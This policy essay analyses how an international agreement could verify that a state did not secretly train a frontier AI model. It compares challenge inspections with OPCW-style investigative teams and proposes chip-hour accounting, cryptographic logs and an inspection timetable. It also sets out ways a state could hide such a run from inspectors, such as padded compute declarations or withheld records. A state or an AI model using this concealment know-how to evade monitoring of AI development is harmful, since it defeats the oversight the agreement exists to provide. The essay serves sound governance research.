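Counting the chips would be easy. They would fill about 1,250 servers, so a team working around the clock for 84 hours would have to check only about 15 an hour. The count would also expose little beyond what the inspectors came to see. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that inspectors using only their own senses would notice a data centre's layout, hardware and cabling.

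State B could then say that the chips had spent those 35 days answering customers' questions. At full load, a 10-megawatt hall would use about 8,400 megawatt-hours in that time for either kind of work, so the electricity bill wouldn't show which it had done. The computers' records might, but the Convention's rules on managed access let the inspected state log off its computers. This mostly protects unrelated secrets in a chemical plant, but it would hide the best evidence in a data centre.

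Even full access to the computers might not reveal an unauthorised run. Wasil and colleagues think inspections could probably detect one only if the chips kept activity logs. Harack and colleagues describe a way to make such records hard to forge. During a run, the equipment would issue cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from the data without revealing it. If State B later had to show inspectors the data, they could recalculate the strings and see whether anyone had changed it. An inspection could then produce strong evidence within days, if the equipment was in the hall before the run began. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after about five years of serious effort.

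### Three teams on the same case

Now suppose State A gives its evidence to the organisation's staff in confidence. The Director-General creates one team to test State B's declarations and another to establish whether the run took place. The members later vote to create a third team to identify who ordered the run. The times in the table come from the Syrian teams.

| Team | What it could learn | Likely time | Secrets exposed | Who can stop it |
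|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Whether State B can account for its chips and their work | Months for each round of questions, with no certain end | National computing capacity and how the state uses it | State B, by withholding records or visas |
| Fact-finding | Whether the run probably took place | Twelve weeks to more than six years | Witnesses' identities and other states' intelligence | State B on its own territory |
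| Attribution | Which company, ministry or military unit ordered the run | Four months or more | Names, budgets and possibly military programmes | More than a third of the members voting, when they decide on the mandate |

The declaration team would ask State B what its chips had been used for. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so every hour of chip use that State B can explain leaves less room for a secret run. But slightly inaccurate accounts could hide the suspected run, which took 8.4 million chip-hours (10,000 chips for 840 hours). A company with 100,000 such chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days, so the run would be less than 4 per cent of the total.

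More detailed accounts would narrow that margin but expose more than a visit to one hall would. Daley warns that monitoring data could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities support national security work.

The fact-finding team could start outside State B, with satellite images, suppliers' records and former employees, but it would have nothing comparable to the patients and bodies that reached Turkey from Khan Shaykhun. Harack and colleagues expect interviews to work poorly when the stakes are high, because a government can keep witnesses away from investigators or employ only people it trusts. State A's intelligence might fill the gap, but Baker and colleagues note that third parties find such intelligence hard to verify.

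Some evidence could improve with time, because someone might leak a copy of the model if State B put it to use. If the agreement also required each state to register a digital fingerprint of every declared model, investigators could check whether the leaked copy matched one, much as the OPCW compared the sarin used at Ltamenah with Syria's surrendered stockpile. The lack of a match would be weaker evidence than the sarin comparison, because even a small change to a declared model changes its fingerprint.

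The attribution team would have to establish whether a company had hidden the run from its government or the government had ordered it. The answer would affect the remedy, since an innocent government could punish the company and open the company's other sites to inspectors. Budgets, chip leases and login records might show who approved the run, but the suspects would hold most of this evidence.

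If the fact-finding and attribution teams worked as fast as those that investigated Khan Shaykhun, they would take almost seven months in total. Most Syrian cases took years. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) estimates that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so State B might have replaced the model before the attribution team reported.

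### What teams would do better

An investigative team can start work before anyone knows which site to inspect. A request for a challenge inspection has to name a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten class such inspections as a way to check facilities already under control, not to find hidden ones. In this case, State A knows the address. If it knew only that State B had bought more chips than it had declared, it could not name a site, but the declaration team could still begin.

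Investigative teams also spare governments from making a formal accusation. Bertha thinks the teams that investigated Syria relieved states of the burden of making the first request. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspect had a great power as its patron. Syria fits that pattern, but the explanation is incomplete, because no patron could have vetoed a request at the OPCW and the United States did not request an inspection of Iran either. In an AI case, states would still fear retaliation or an inspection that found nothing.

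That relief would be smaller in a dispute between two great powers. If State A were the only country with the intelligence to spot the run, State B would guess that State A had reported it. Smaller countries would benefit more, since they might depend on State B for trade or access to AI.

Investigations could also become routine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends a follow-up investigation whenever there is reason to suspect a violation. The proposal concerns export controls, but the same rule in an AI agreement would make an inquiry less insulting.

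Investigators who stay on a case can also check each new answer against earlier ones. The UN Special Commission inspected Iraq's weapons programmes from 1991 to 1999. Åke Sellström was one of its chief inspectors and later led the UN's 2013 investigation in Syria. In *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, he recalls that Iraq's declaration grew from three pages to more than ten thousand during the commission's work. An 84-hour inspection could not have produced that result, although the commission was also backed by sanctions and occasional air strikes.

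Finally, a majority can create a team against the suspect's wishes, as the OPCW's members did in 2018. This works only in an agreement with many members. If State A and State B were the only members, State B could block any team by voting no. *Who Watches?*, a study by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues of verification in arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, found that in 58 of the 61 bilateral arrangements, the two parties inspected each other without an outside body.

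### Why teams might fail

State B could obstruct an investigative team by refusing visas, giving partial answers and waiting. It could do much the same to a challenge inspection, but its refusal would become obvious within days, because an outright refusal to admit inspectors would breach a clear duty with a known deadline. Delay over a document request can go on for years before other members agree that it is obstruction. State A may need to decide quickly whether to resume its own unrestricted training, so an early refusal could be more useful to it than a careful report a year later.

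Daley says that a monitoring system supplies "information, not a warning" if it detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model, so he wants continuous monitoring and a rapid challenge process. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes challenge inspections, for sites suspected of exceeding limits on computing power. It argues that the OPCW's combination of inspections, sampling and declarations makes a covert programme hard to maintain. Syria is a strong counterexample, because its government kept undeclared bombs for more than a decade while inspectors were visiting the country.

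Temporary teams are also slow to start. Sellström, a former senior scientific adviser to the Joint Investigative Mechanism, writes that it had no permanent trained staff. He estimates that it worked effectively for only about six months under each mandate. An AI team would be harder to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies.

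States would probably also dispute an investigative team's mandate. Bertha notes that the major powers agreed on the early Syrian teams but disagreed once teams began to assign responsibility. The same could happen under an AI agreement, where the accused might be one of the powers whose support the organisation needs to survive.

Opponents can dismiss a report if they distrust the people who wrote it. Sellström found that many people outside the West regard inspection bodies as instruments of Western control. He also admits that some of the mechanism's investigators thought the guilty party was obvious and refused to consider alternatives. Their refusal is a fair reason to be suspicious of a report even when its conclusion is correct.

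The UN Special Commission could never guarantee that Iraq had disarmed, and it left open questions about leftover weapons and the progress of research. Fear that Iraq still had biological weapons was one motive for the American-led invasion of 2003. The team that searched for them afterwards reported finding none. An unanswered question about State B's chips could likewise become an argument for sabotaging its data centres. In a long investigation, inspectors need a way to report that something remains unexplained without implying guilt.

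The history of nuclear inspections offers some support for short-notice visits that are less dramatic than a challenge inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, at first concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Additional agreements then made it politically easier to visit suspect sites, and such visits became much more frequent. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure under the stronger rules.

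That covers only known violations, because nobody can count the ones inspectors missed. States also choose whether to accept the stronger rules, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the most worrying states can decline the most intrusive inspections. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that access should be easy to request, but it doesn't show how to obtain access from a state determined to refuse.

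### State B is not Syria

The United States and Russia jointly demanded that Syria disarm, and a Security Council resolution made its duties binding, yet Syria obstructed the OPCW for 11 years. If State B were the United States or China, it could veto any such resolution, and a threat of force would risk war between nuclear powers. It would have less to fear than Syria did and could obstruct more openly.

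In one respect, however, State A would have more leverage than the OPCW had. Syria lost little when the other members suspended its vote, but State B would lose valuable warning of State A's activities if State A stopped declaring its own training runs. In Daley's imagined agreement, both sides accept monitoring because each wants this warning about the other. State A would lose this leverage if State B believed that one secret run could give it a lasting lead, because State B would then care less about future warnings.

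Companies complicate the comparison further. The Syrian government controlled the weapons and the records, but in an AI case a private company might own the data hall, the code and the customer data, and it could lobby its government to resist inspectors. Daley notes that disputes over commercial confidentiality helped defeat a verification protocol for biological weapons.

One response is to limit what inspectors see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking whether the remote monitors on randomly chosen chips or racks have been tampered with. That would suit routine checks at declared sites. It would not help much here, because a hall of 10,000 chips might fall below the size limit and its owner would not have installed the monitors.

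Companies would also give investigators sources of evidence that Syria's army did not. Scher suggests requiring several independent employees, for instance five or more from different divisions, to attest regularly that no prohibited research is under way. Hiding such research would then require several people to lie, any of whom might later talk. Large AI companies have offices, suppliers and customers abroad, so other members could use their own laws to obtain some records. This last point is an inference, and the approach would not help against a secret military project with few foreign contacts.

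The Syrian teams also inherited a treaty, a system of declarations and a network of laboratories. An AI team would need to build equivalents before it could work well. It could simplify its task by checking only whether the run exceeded the limit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that inspectors must be as capable as those they inspect to judge what an AI system can do, but not to take physical measurements. A team that counted chip-hours could leave others to judge how dangerous the model was.

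### Combining teams with challenge inspections

Bertha proposes two remedies for the Convention: restoring confidence in challenge inspections or making some of the special teams permanent. A new AI agreement could build confidence in challenge inspections and set up permanent teams from the start.

The permanent part would be a trained team with its powers written into the agreement, so that no one would have to win a vote on its mandate during a crisis. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also favour a new, purpose-built inspectorate. In Baker's history, the strongest nuclear systems all followed weaker ones, which suggests starting early even if the first version is weak. He recommends giving the initial system flexible powers that members can expand when they have the political will.

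The authority to name those responsible would be the hardest part to agree on, since a great power might refuse to sign an agreement that included it. A possible compromise, again an inference, is to let the team say which organisation ran the training and leave it to courts to name individuals. This would answer State A's main question and provoke less resistance.

#### What would start an investigation?

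Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual patterns of computing to trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation, which OPCW members have been reluctant to do. Their proposed network would monitor power grids, chip exports, cloud services and data that operators volunteer. But it would get little data from a hidden data center with its own generators, and harmless projects would sometimes set off alarms. It would be safer for an alarm to start an inquiry by the permanent team, which could ask for an explanation before sending inspectors.

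Challenge inspections would be for urgent cases, such as a run still in progress or signs that staff were moving chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, both initial members of the council must approve an inspection. Another version of the text, *Article X*, requires only a majority. In a council of two, a majority is still both members, so this would matter only after others joined. The Convention's rule, under which three quarters of the council must vote to stop an inspection, would serve State A better.

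Harack and colleagues warn that a state might demand access for reasons unrelated to the agreement, such as spying, and making requests easy would encourage this. A yearly limit on requests would reduce the risk, but governments would argue over the number. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. They had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that would have required the inspections.

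#### Deadlines and dissent

Fixed deadlines should require the team to publish what it has found so far, whether or not it has reached a conclusion. A 30-day limit on the whole inquiry would favour a state that stalled until the limit passed. The timetable below illustrates how State A's case might run and is not a published proposal.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The team orders State B to preserve the hall's logs, model files and network records |
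| 1 | Inspectors enter the hall, unless three quarters of the council has voted to stop them |
| 10 | State B explains what the chips did during the 35 days |
| 30 | The team publishes an interim report |
| Every 90 days after that | The team reports new evidence and lists what State B has not answered |
| 365 | The team says who ordered the run, or why it cannot tell |

The order to preserve records would fill a gap in the Convention's rules, which require the inspected state to monitor the site's exits but not its computer network. State B could still delete its files, but the missing records would then be a separate breach that is easier to prove than the training run.

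Team members should sign each report and attach any dissent. Sellström's experience suggests assigning a team member to develop the best innocent explanation. In this case that person would try to show that the hall had been serving customers. Daley also proposes a panel, trusted by both sides, to test disputed technical claims. It would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are.

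#### If only two states take part

State A and State B might prefer a bilateral agreement. Chennery and colleagues recommend bilateral oversight for the near term, while preparing for an international inspectorate. A bilateral agreement would have no majority to create a team and no neutral council to rule on a request, so the two states would have to agree on every power in advance.

They could also station inspectors permanently at each other's largest sites. For 13 years, starting late in the Cold War, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access of this kind can often substitute for monitoring technology that is not ready. Resident inspectors can start work without anyone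 making an accusation, and they would be present during a run instead of arriving afterwards. But they would see nothing at a hall that State B had kept secret, so State A would still need the right to demand a visit elsewhere.

Both states would also have to agree beforehand on the consequences of a refusal. Daley suggests graduated ones, such as stricter inspections or the loss of reciprocal access to markets. State A could add the right to suspend its own declarations if inspectors were still outside the hall after a fixed number of days. State B would then know what would follow if it kept them out, and State A would have a response to try before considering sabotage or force.
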